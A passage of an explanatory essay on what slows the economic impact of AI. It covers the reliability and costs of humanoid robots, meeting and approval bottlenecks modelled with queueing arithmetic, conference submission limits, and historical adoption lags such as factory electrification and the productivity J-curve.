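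The result also came quickly. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain had seen no sign that Figure's robot could tidy anywhere except the room in the company's demonstration.

### Long jobs and mistakes that can't be undone

A robot that finishes 56% of its chores is impressive as research but not much use to a household, because somebody has to check on it and finish the rest. To complete long jobs reliably, a robot has to be nearly perfect at each step. If a job has 20 independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, the success rate falls to 36%, and at 99.9% it rises to 98%. The multiplication is the same as in Kremer's O-ring theory, except that a failed step here ruins the whole job instead of reducing its value.

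The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often Figure's robot handled each object correctly. A 40% success rate with about 14 toys implies about 94% per toy, and a 62% success rate with four towels implies about 89% per towel. The robot was probably better at each toy than at each towel, but it scored lowest on the toys because there were more of them. To clear up all 14 toys 95% of the time, it would need to succeed with each toy 99.6% of the time, which means failing about one-seventeenth as often. These estimates assume that failures are independent. They probably cluster in awkward homes, in which case the robot would do better than this in an easy home and worse in a difficult one.

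Robots need less precision if they notice their mistakes and try again. Suppose a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time and can retry a failed step once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and a 20-step job succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. Figure's robot can already do some of this. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot fails to pick up the last object in a room, changes its angle and tries again.

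Retrying works only if the first attempt did no lasting damage. A robot can pick up a toy it has dropped, but an electrician who drills through a water pipe has flooded the house, and a carer who lets a patient fall may have broken the patient's hip. Programmers rarely face this problem, because they can test code on a copy and revert a bad change. AI agents can therefore make many mistakes and still produce a good program. A robot needs to be much more reliable before anyone will let it learn on the job with a patient.

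### Machines that need building, charging and repairing

When a company releases a better AI model, millions of people can start using it the same day. Robots already in use can receive a better model just as quickly, but every additional robot has to come out of a factory, and someone has to charge and repair it.

Figure says its Figure 03 robot runs for five hours, carries up to 20 kg and moves at 1.2 metres a second, a little below normal walking pace. Five hours may be enough for a home, but a factory shift is longer. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, designed its new Walker S3 to address this problem. *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the robot carries two batteries, each of which can be replaced in 30 seconds and lasts for 3,000 charges. These are the maker's specifications, and factories have not yet had time to test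 them because UBTech announced the robot only on 29 November 2026.

Robots with legs are also harder to make safe. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American points out that a humanoid falls over if it loses power, and that stopping a fall requires fast, forceful movements that endanger anyone nearby. For this reason, the roboticist prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head. Even so, the roboticist now expects home robots in six years at the earliest, down from a previous estimate of at least 15.

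### Robots shipped, at work and paying for themselves

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research, cited in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 in the first half, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The counts are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that another firm counted 19,100 for the same six months, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese manufacturers alone.

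Most of these robots do not replace workers. According to Counterpoint figures in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026), more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data. Another 19% worked as guides or shop assistants. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and public venues, according to DIGITIMES.

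Even a robot in a factory may be there only for a trial. Car plants are the best-documented case, but carmakers publish few exact comparisons between robots and human workers. BMW has tested Figure's robots at its South Carolina plant, where they move parts from containers into trolleys. In August 2026 the company's vice-president for logistics said "they're still slower than humans" but gave no figure, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

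Xiaomi, which makes cars as well as phones, has published success rates for its humanoid robots. They succeed 98% of the time at a station that fits self-tapping nuts, one percentage point below people, and 90% of the time when they sort console covers and fold bins, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). At the nut station, the robots therefore fail twice as often as people. If the station handled one car a minute, a robot would fail about every 50 minutes and a person about every 100. The battery maker CATL claims that humanoids plug connectors into its battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. Rivière and Denain consider this notable because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag.

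Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but argue that this is not the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But longer hours make up for only part of the difference. In an hour-long demonstration of parcel sorting, Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and at that speed it would need 20 hours to do five hours of human work. Longer hours would not help on an assembly line where each car stops for a minute, because a slow robot would delay every car.

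A robot can also do useful work without earning back its cost. Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has carried plastic containers in a Georgia warehouse since 2024 for the logistics company GXO, which pays for the service. Agility said in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers there. The deployment had lasted well over a year by then, but a person moving one container a minute could have done the same work in about 1,700 hours, which is less than a full working year.

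A small amount of human help can cancel the savings from a robot. Rivière and Denain put the price of a Figure 03 at $130,000. Suppose a factory uses one for four years and spends $10,000 a year on repairs, so the robot costs $42,500 a year, while a worker on one shift costs $50,000. If the robot works two shifts at half the worker's speed, it replaces one worker and saves the factory $7,500 a year. But if a person has to help it for a tenth of that time, the help takes a fifth of a worker's year and costs $10,000, so the factory loses $2,500. In this invented example, making the robot more reliable would be enough to turn the loss into a profit.

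Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called them a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", Carscoops reports, and a senior executive at General Motors has doubted whether factory robots need legs. Car factories are already full of robot arms that weld the same joint thousands of times a day. Machines may therefore take over much more physical work without many humanoids, and humanoid shipments are a poor measure of how much physical work machines do.

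### Physical work that machines already do

Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses. Most have little autonomy, but some now handle goods as well as move them. Its Vulcan robot works at close to human speed, picking items such as books and bags of sweets out of storage pods and stowing them. In some warehouses, Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people can. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that machines like these succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

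These robots handle thousands of different objects, so variety alone doesn't prevent automation. Their owners have removed the other difficulties. Vulcan works in an area without people, on shelves that Amazon designed, and alerts a person when it can't handle an item. An employee has to bring Stretch to the container. A warehouse can make these arrangements because it repeats the same task all day in one building, whereas an electrician works in a different house every week and can't redesign each one first.

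Driverless taxis operate on public roads, where nobody can clear people out of the way. Waymo, the largest American operator, gave about 15 million rides in 2025. Driving requires almost no handling of objects, which is the hardest part of most physical work to automate. Roads also have standard markings and rules, companies can map them in advance, and cars were already reliable and mass-produced. Similar advantages let mining companies use thousands of driverless lorries on sites they control.

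A crash can't be undone, which probably helps explain why driverless taxis took so long. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo, and the public could first take rides without a driver in 2020, in Phoenix, Arizona. But a car that is unsure what to do can usually slow down or stop, and remote staff can advise it, whereas a robot holding a patient halfway out of bed can't safely stop.

Even a driverless taxi can be delayed until a person arrives to help. In early 2026, Waymo was paying couriers from the delivery company DoorDash in Atlanta to close car doors that passengers had left open, because the cars can't drive away with a door open. Closing a door takes only a few seconds, but someone had to be there to do it. Waymo said its future vehicles would close their own doors.

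## Why decisions that need several people stay slow

Four of the ten weeks in the terminal company's project are spent on joint decisions about what the tipping feature should do and whether to release it. AI can now do most of the reading and drafting in those weeks. But unlike the shop trial, which better robots might one day take over, these decisions still need people to find time for them, agree on them and take responsibility for them.

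### What people do when they decide together

A meeting or a sign-off can serve four purposes, and AI affects each of them differently.

| Purpose | At the terminal company | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pool what each person knows | A lawyer knows the rules on who owns a tip, and a support manager knows which button customers press by mistake | Faster, if somebody has written the knowledge down |
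| Settle conflicting interests | Finance wants a fee on every tip, but sales has promised shops that there won't be one | Little change, possibly slower |
| Commit people to act | The head of support agrees to train staff before the launch | Little change |
| Fix who answers for the result | An officer at the partner bank signs the approval | Little change for one decision, harder for many |

AI helps most with pooling knowledge. It can search old contracts and meeting transcripts and show the product manager the rule about tips before anyone meets. It can't pass on what the support manager has noticed but never written down.

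Even a perfect analysis may not resolve a conflict of interest. AI might estimate how much money a fee would raise and how many shops would leave because of it. Finance and sales could both believe the estimate and still disagree, because finance is responsible for revenue and sales for keeping customers. One side then has to give way or be overruled by someone senior. AI could even prolong the argument, because each department can now produce a thirty-page case overnight and the other has to reply to it. This risk is plausible but has not been measured.

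A head of support who has promised in front of colleagues to train the staff will find it awkward to back out. AI can write the training plan and send reminders, but it can't promise the support team's time unless the head of support has authorized it to. Delegating that authority would also be a joint decision, but the company would have to make it only once.

The bank signs so that customers and regulators know whom to question if tips go missing. A signature serves this purpose poorly if the signer had no time to understand the release, which becomes more likely when AI multiplies the number of things to sign. The law also requires some human approvals.

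### Finding a time when everyone is free

Some of the delay comes from finding a time when everyone can meet. If each person is free in 30% of the half-hour slots in a working week, independently of the others, then five people are all free in 0.3⁵ of the slots, or about one in 412. With sixteen slots in a working day, they wait about five weeks on average for a shared free slot.

| People | Share of slots when all are free | Average wait |
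|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0.7 working days |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.3 working days |
| 4 | 0.8% | 7.7 working days |
| 5 | 0.24% | 25.7 working days |

Real waits can be shorter than calculated here, because colleagues keep similar hours, which makes common gaps more likely, and cancel minor meetings to make room for important ones. Microsoft also reports that 57% of meetings are ad hoc calls without a calendar invitation. But waits can be longer when a meeting needs two hours, since it fits into far fewer gaps than one that needs thirty minutes. The five weeks are therefore an illustration of how quickly the wait can grow, not a forecast. In this calculation, each additional person more than triples it.

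An AI scheduling assistant would find the common slot instantly, but the slot would still be five weeks away. Skipping the meeting would save much more time. If the same five people each signed a document in their own next free half-hour, the last signature would arrive after about seven slots on average, or less than half a day. This works only if nobody needs to hear what the others think. If the fourth person asks for a change, the first three have to review the document again.

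### Email took less time, but meetings did not

AI could also shorten the wait by giving people more free time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft.

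| Hours per week | Before the trial | Effect of receiving the assistant | Effect of using it in at least half of the weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Recurring meetings | 2.3 | +0.03 | +0.06 |

None of the changes in meeting time is statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to have detected a real fall. The estimated change of +0.08 hours (about five minutes) per week has a margin of error that runs from about half a minute less to about ten minutes more.

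Lack of use doesn't explain this, because people used the assistant more in meetings than anywhere else, mostly to produce summaries. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that better meetings may attract more work, such as brainstorming that people used to do alone. But that should have changed the kinds of meetings people attended, and Dillon and colleagues found little sign of it. They favour a simpler explanation, that workers can change how they answer email on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. Workers with the assistant did become slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could decide for themselves.

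The typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with the assistant, because Microsoft limited each firm to 300 licences. Teams with more licences didn't reduce their meetings either, but even in those teams only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. The trial therefore didn't test what happens when a whole firm adopts AI and changes its habits.

Contrary to the general pattern, AI did speed up some shared work where people could contribute at different times. Documents that several people worked on took twelve days to finish on average, and regular users of the assistant finished theirs about three days sooner. In a later version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved two hours a week on email among the 80% of workers who used it in the second half of the trial. They still detect no shift in the amount or mix of work that people did.

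The scheduling arithmetic suggests why saving one person time does so little for a group. An extra 1.3 hours is about 3% of a working week. If all five people gained that time and made it available for meetings, their average wait would fall from about five weeks to three, but if only one of them did, the wait would still be more than four and a half weeks. People might also choose not to make the time available, because regular users in the trial gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted concentration, which many people would rather protect from meetings.

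### Needing fewer people

The assistant in that trial summarised and drafted, but agents can now carry out most of a small project. Some meetings are then unnecessary because agents do the work of the people who would have attended. *Compressing Coordination with AI at Decathlon China* (2026), from the HKU Centre for AI, Management and Organization, describes how four AI agents acted as product manager, engineer, designer and tester for a new feature at the sports retailer's Chinese business. Setup took two hours, the agents' work took another two, and debugging took an hour and a half. The centre reports that a usable prototype was ready in an afternoon, when it would otherwise have taken four to six weeks.

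This is good evidence that a lot of coordination exists only to pool knowledge. Firms hold meetings between designers and engineers because few people can do both jobs, and one person with several agents can come close. But the evidence covers a single feature, and the centre compares the time it took with an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. A prototype also requires very little from anyone else. The agent acting as product manager had no budget to defend and no promises to keep, so the four agents had no conflicting interests to settle. Releasing a feature to customers usually involves departments whose interests do conflict.

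There is little systematic evidence about AI in group decisions. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) is a field study of work meetings at a firm, but only ten people attended both in the week without AI feedback and in the following week with it. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform for live experiments with groups of people and agents. It explains that such experiments have been rare because researchers had to build a system for each one to bring participants together at the same time, pass messages between them and let agents take part.

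A firm can also involve fewer people in a decision without using agents, by letting each site decide for itself. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether firms organised this way are more likely to use AI. It used a British government survey that scores firms from 0 to 1 on management practices such as setting targets and tracking performance. Among 1,292 firms that considered AI relevant to their business, those scoring 0.1 higher in 2020 were 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023. The figure is about 2.8 points in slides from September 2026, *More Than Just Plug & Play*. The researchers found no such link for robots, specialised software or specialised equipment.

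Only firms with several sites answered the questions about who decides. Among 574 of them, those that decided on new products only at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI. Coyle and colleagues suggest that people close to the work are better at noticing where AI would help. Firms that centralised hiring were 5.2 percentage points less likely to use AI, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Because the two differences are so similar, the survey gives little reason to think that product decisions matter more than hiring decisions.

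The management scores date from three years before the data on AI use, so AI use in 2023 can't have caused them. The scores didn't predict the use of robots, which suggests that well-managed firms don't simply buy more of every technology. But something else, such as fierce competition, could have led firms both to hand decisions to their sites and to try AI. Coyle and colleagues say that their findings on decentralisation are not causal. To establish a cause, researchers would need some firms to decentralise at random, or because of an event unrelated to AI.

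The survey also measures whether firms use AI, not how fast they make decisions. According to the September slides, 44% of British firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by 2025, compared with 24% of those with fewer than ten. Large firms usually need more people to agree, which evidently doesn't stop them from adopting AI, though it could still limit what they gain from it.

### How a small increase in work can create a long queue

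A decision that needs only one signature can still take weeks if the signer has a queue. In the simplest model of a queue,

average wait = average handling time × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time that the approver is busy. Suppose that the officer at the partner bank is busy 80% of the time and AI then helps the bank's customers submit more.

| Increase in submissions | Time the approver is busy | Average wait, in handling times |
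|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 4 |
| 10% | 88% | 7.3 |
| 18.75% | 95% | 19 |
| 25% | 100% | Grows without limit |

If each submission takes an hour to handle, an increase of just under 19% in submissions lengthens the average wait from four working hours to nineteen. The officer spends as long on each submission as before, but now has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy day.

The model assumes that one approver handles submissions in order, that submissions arrive at random, and that handling times have a standard deviation equal to their average. If every submission took the same time, the waits would be half as long. The figures are also long-run averages. A queue takes time to build up, so a busy fortnight would cause shorter waits than these, and a sensible bank would hire someone before the wait reached nineteen hours.

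AI can help the approver too. If it cut the handling time by a fifth in the 95% case, the officer would be busy 76% of the time and the wait would fall from 19 hours to about two and a half. This is a good reason to give AI to the people at the bottleneck before everyone else.

Handling cases faster doesn't always shorten the wait. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) analyses a model in which AI speeds up most cases, but a few mistakes go unnoticed and later need lengthy corrections. Suppose an approver takes exactly 60 minutes per case and is busy half the time, so the average wait is 30 minutes. With AI, each case takes 30 minutes, but one in twenty later needs another six hours. The average time per case falls to 48 minutes, yet the average wait rises to 59 minutes because other cases are held up behind the long corrections. If the approver had been busy 95% of the time before AI,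 the same change would have roughly halved the wait, from 9.5 hours to 4.7. These figures are invented and the paper is theoretical, so neither shows how often real offices are in either position.

In their model, as the queue grows, every minute spent on one case delays more of the others, so a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down will check fewer cases and check them less thoroughly. He and colleagues found something similar at the software company, where the queue eased because more code skipped detailed human review. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how approval can become a formality once decisions arrive much faster than anyone can verify them. Someone at the bank would still sign the form, but without being able to know what they were approving.

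*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the work exceeds that limit, the organisation has to add reviewers, pause its less important agents or let the work wait. Academic conferences have to make this choice more publicly than most organisations.

### A conference that rationed submissions

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the last two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI now lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them or the field. The committee of 99 researchers that chooses the papers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for the 2027 conference, and perhaps many more without new limits. After lengthy discussions, the committee voted for several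 such limits.

Nobody may be an author of more than five papers. Authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the work. STOC also requires them to post each paper publicly, and one of them must record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* states that the committee will treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, although some may have dropped out at the video deadline two weeks after submissions closed. The number therefore doubled despite the limits and exceeded the committee's range. The limits may have prevented a larger increase, but this can't be checked without a STOC 2027 that had no limits.

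Unlike the bank officer, a conference announces all its decisions on a fixed date, in this case 1 February 2027, so extra papers reduce the attention each one gets instead of lengthening the wait. If three committee members read each paper, 800 papers would mean 24 per member, and 1,665 would mean 50 per member in about three months. Outside reviewers do some of this work. Reviewers may use AI to check proofs and find earlier results, but the committee wants AI to "support, not replace, their judgment".

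The videos put most of the extra work on authors. AI may write a fifth paper almost as easily as a first, but a person has to understand each one well enough to present it. Reviewers don't have to watch every video, because that would take 555 to 833 hours, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports the added effort but raises the concern that the videos could disadvantage non-native English speakers and that the five-paper cap could hurt students whose adviser co-authors many papers.

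Rationing can also exclude good work. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now lets each person submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no such author. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, but they say many were excellent. They also limit each author to twenty papers, which would have affected fewer than 0.2% of the previous year's authors.

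The organisers of ICLR distinguish between judging whether a paper is correct and judging whether it matters. AI can take over more and more of the first job, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs completely. But a conference has a limited number of places, and researchers disagree about which problems deserve them. A proof checker can't settle this conflict of interests, because the competing papers may all be correct.

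### Telling a useful check from a useless one

STOC's committee believes its judgement is worth protecting. A sceptic could reply that many approvals in ordinary firms are unnecessary. After a mistake, a manager requires an extra signature, and nobody removes the requirement because whoever did would be blamed for the next mistake, while the benefit of faster work would be spread across the whole firm. Some of the human code reviews that the software company gave up may have been unnecessary too.

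*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists several measures a firm can use, including how long approvers spend on each item, how often they reject a proposal, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The rejection rate is the easiest to collect but can be very misleading. Suppose a manager checks 1,000 contract changes a year, and each check costs $60, for a total of $60,000. One change in a hundred contains a mistake that would cost $50,000. A manager who catches 60% of the mistakes saves $300,000, while one who catches 10% saves $50,000, which is less than the checks cost. Yet both managers approve more than 99% of the changes, so their rejection rates look similar.

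The firm could quickly tell the two managers apart by planting errors. If it slipped twenty faulty contracts into the pile, the first manager would catch about twelve and the second about two. The firm could instead skip the check on a random half of the contracts and count the mistakes that got through, which would be more realistic but far slower. To reliably distinguish a 1% mistake rate from the 0.4% that a good manager would leave, it would need about 3,000 contracts in each half, which would take six years to collect.

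Neither test would capture everything a check does. People may prepare a contract more carefully because they know someone will read it, so a manager who never finds a mistake may still be preventing them. Planted errors also test only whether an approver notices faults, and some approvals have other purposes. The finance director's sign-off on the tipping feature may never catch an error, but it can force the product team to consider the fee. The company could look for that effect by comparing early drafts with the version finance signed. It could also check whether departments that hadn't signed were slower to do their part, which would suggest that signing commits people. For accountability, it should ask whether the approver had enough time and information to refuse and the authority to stop the work, because otherwise the signature only determines who gets the blame.

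A firm can drop some approvals and keep others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests letting automated rules handle actions that are low-risk and reversible, and keeping human approval for those that are unusual, have a large impact or can't be undone. In the queueing model, exempting a fifth of the submissions would reduce an approver's load from 95% to 76% and the average wait from 19 handling times to about three. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the exempt items are likely to be the quick ones.

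For reversible work, a firm could also go ahead unless an approver objected within two days. The approver could still refuse, and nobody would wait more than two days, although silence might only mean that the approver hadn't read the proposal. The terminal company could adopt either rule immediately for its own lawyers and security team, but not for the partner bank.

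## How long earlier technologies took to change how firms work

The terminal company could start releasing low-risk changes automatically tomorrow. If it doesn't start for three years, that delay is an adoption lag. Unlike a human bottleneck, the lag ends once the company reorganises, even if no machine has improved.

In a company's records, a lag that ends once the company changes how it works looks the same as a lasting bottleneck. Suppose a coding agent makes coding almost instant, cutting a project from ten weeks to seven. A year later, the company changes how it works. Staff decide what a feature should do by trying out a prototype, which takes half a week instead of two weeks, and AI does the code review that used to take a week. A project now takes four and a half weeks, nearly all of it spent on the shop trial and the approvals. Two and a half of the earlier seven weeks were therefore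 a lag, but nobody could have worked that out from the seven-week total.

### Telling a lag from a bottleneck

The best way to tell a lag from a bottleneck is to compare firms that have the same tools but organise their work differently. If the reorganised firms produce more, the others are lagging, but if every firm is held up at the same step, that step is probably a bottleneck. The business software company that told its engineers to double their output offers a rough comparison. Adopting AI raised output far more in its newer repositories than in its older ones. That looks like a lag, although old code may also be harder for AI to work on.

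Work piles up in front of a person whether their step is necessary or just a habit, so a queue is weaker evidence than it seems that the step is needed.

The timing of gains is a better clue. If gains keep growing while the tools stay the same, firms must be learning to use them. This is hard to observe with AI because developers keep releasing better models. Older technologies are easier to study because firms have already finished adapting to them.

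### One motor in place of one steam engine

The best-known case is the electric motor. In the late 1980s economists were puzzled that American productivity was growing slowly even though firms had bought so many computers. The economic historian Paul David answered in a 1990 essay, "The Dynamo and the Computer", that factories had gone through something similar with electricity around 1900.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electricity replaced. A steam engine or water wheel turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the factory floor. Pulleys and leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the main shaft broke, a whole room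 or even the whole factory stopped.

Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machines in 1883. Early buyers mostly changed only the source of power. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement, near the engine it had replaced, drove 1,200 looms on the floors above through belts and pulleys, as the engine had.

This saved very little money. Even group drive, a later arrangement in which several motors each turned a short shaft, typically cut coal use by only 20–25%. Fuel made up between 0.5% and 3% of production costs, so the saving was at most 0.75% of the total (a quarter of 3%). Unlimited free software is worth little in Jones and Tonetti's formula because software, like fuel, is a small share of costs.

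### A motor on every machine

Some manufacturers went further and gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. This often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as sharing motors among groups of machines, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor only had to handle its group's average load.

Electric drive let owners place machines in the order of the work instead of where the shaft required, so materials moved a short distance from one machine to the next. With no shafts overhead, cranes could lift heavy parts anywhere in the building. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without adding floor area. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

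In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports at engineering meetings. They said output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These were enthusiasts describing their own factories, so the typical gain was probably smaller, but even a tenth of the reported gain would exceed the 0.75% from saving coal.

Most factories didn't follow for another twenty years. The table combines Devine's figures with the 1919 share from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

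| Decade | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Growth in manufacturing output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | From under 5% to 25% | 14% |
| 1909–1919 | From 25% to just over 50% | 12% |
| 1919–1929 | From just over 50% to about 78% | 72% |

Factories adopted electricity at roughly the same rate in the 1910s and the 1920s, but output per hour grew six times as much in the 1920s. The number of motors can't explain that difference, but how factories used them might. Group drive, in which one motor ran several machines, was still common until the 1920s, when firms built many new plants around unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor.

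### Why factories waited

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose a new plant could make an item for $75 in wages and materials, plus $20 to pay for the building and machines. An owner whose old plant is already paid for makes the same item for $90. Anyone starting from nothing would build the new plant, but the existing owner would lose $5 an item by switching, so it makes sense for the owner to wait until the old plant wears out. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

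But some of the delay came from waiting for better technology. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when regional power companies replaced many of the factories' own small generators. Motors had also improved greatly since 1883. A manufacturer who waited until 1920 got a better and cheaper product, so only part of the delay was strictly an adoption lag.

Motors were only one cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour more carefully. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. David and Wright think these changes reinforced one another. They found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could have been higher wages rather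 than motors. Stronger evidence for the role of motors is that industries that electrified more also got more output from each dollar of buildings and machines.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm takes work that at first produces nothing customers can buy. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this distorts productivity statistics. Official accounts record the purchase of a machine as an investment, but they mostly treat money spent on redesigning procedures and training staff to follow them as a cost that creates no asset.

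A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop making products and redesign the firm's work around AI. The new process then raises everyone's output by 15%.

| Year | Workers making products | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
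| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the firm is as productive as before, because the statistics leave out some of what it makes. In the third year measured productivity rises by 28%. This overstates the gain, partly because the starting figure was too low and partly because it ignores the twenty worker-years spent on the redesign. If the new process lasts five years, that labour averages four workers a year, so the firm needs the equivalent of 104 workers to produce 115 units, a true gain of about 11% over year 0. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

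Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the idea to American data. Since nobody records this hidden investment directly, they inferred it from how highly the stock market valued firms that had invested in computers and software. Counting it raised total factor productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official level. The 2018 version of their paper also gives a gap of 11.3% at the end of 2004, which means the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates.

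A widening gap means that, decades after computers had reached ordinary offices, firms were still on balance in the position of years 1 and 2 of the example. So the J-curve can explain why productivity growth looks weak after an important invention, but it doesn't predict when the upturn will come. A dip also isn't evidence that an upturn is coming, because a firm that wasted two years on a useless reorganisation would show the same fall. For AI, the 2018 paper found small but growing effects.

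### Batteries and uneven innovation

Firms could not have avoided some delays by organising themselves better. In the 1970s a carmaker could not have produced a good electric car by rearranging its factory, because the batteries were too poor. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) uses this as one of its main examples. Lead-acid batteries stored little energy for their weight, charged slowly, wore out quickly and gave off explosive hydrogen gas. Nickel-based batteries were good enough for the Toyota Prius of 1997, but a petrol engine still supplied most of the car's power.

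The lithium-ion battery, invented in 1973 and refined in the 1980s, largely removed this technical bottleneck. It made mass-produced electric cars possible, along with modern mobile electronics and the drones that now inspect buildings and survey construction sites. The bottleneck had become more important as other car technologies improved, because better sensors and engine software didn't help a car that couldn't store enough energy.

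Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that such imbalances explain much of the slowdown in American productivity growth since the 1970s. In their model, an industry innovates fastest when its suppliers improve together. They tested this on 462 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007 with an equation that, leaving out other controls, amounts to

industry's productivity growth = a × average growth of its suppliers + b × variance of its suppliers' growth

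The variance measures how unevenly an industry's suppliers are improving. If two equally important suppliers both grow by 10% over five years, the variance is zero. If one grows by 20% and the other not at all, the average is still 10%, but the variance is 0.01. In the baseline estimate, b is −0.744, so the industry with uneven suppliers would grow about 0.74 percentage points less over those five years. In the preferred estimate, doubling the variance is associated with growth about 0.9 percentage points lower.

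The variance of productivity growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, mainly because productivity grew much faster in computers and electronics than in other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if productivity growth had stayed only as uneven among suppliers as it was in 1977–87, manufacturing productivity would have grown by 6.5% every five years between 1997 and 2007, instead of 3.3%. Moving some growth from the ten fastest industries to the slower half, with the average unchanged, would have added 0.6 percentage points. They list pharmaceuticals and printed circuit assembly among the bottleneck industries, and surgical instruments and industrial valves among the industries most harmed by uneven growth in their suppliers.

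A shock such as an oil crisis could create the correlation by hitting suppliers and customers together. To reduce this risk, the researchers also estimated the effect using only the part of American suppliers' growth that matched trends in France, Germany and Britain, and the result barely changed. If the theory is right, suppliers' future unevenness shouldn't matter, and it didn't predict slower growth.

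More seriously, Fernald and Piga (2023) point out in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* that the study's productivity figures look very different from those in other datasets and don't show the familiar ups and downs of American growth, including the mid-1990s speed-up. When they repeated the analysis with better but less detailed data, uneven innovation appeared to help growth slightly, if it had any effect. They call the theory an intriguing but unproven conjecture, which seems fair. The battery story is convincing by itself, but the claim that many such cases add up to a national slowdown depends on which dataset one trusts.

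Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* also predicts a rapid takeoff in productivity if the lagging industries ever catch up, though it admits that this is "perhaps even rash". AI that improved only software would make the imbalance between industries worse, while AI that helped chemists find better battery materials could reduce it.

### Whether organisations will set the pace for AI

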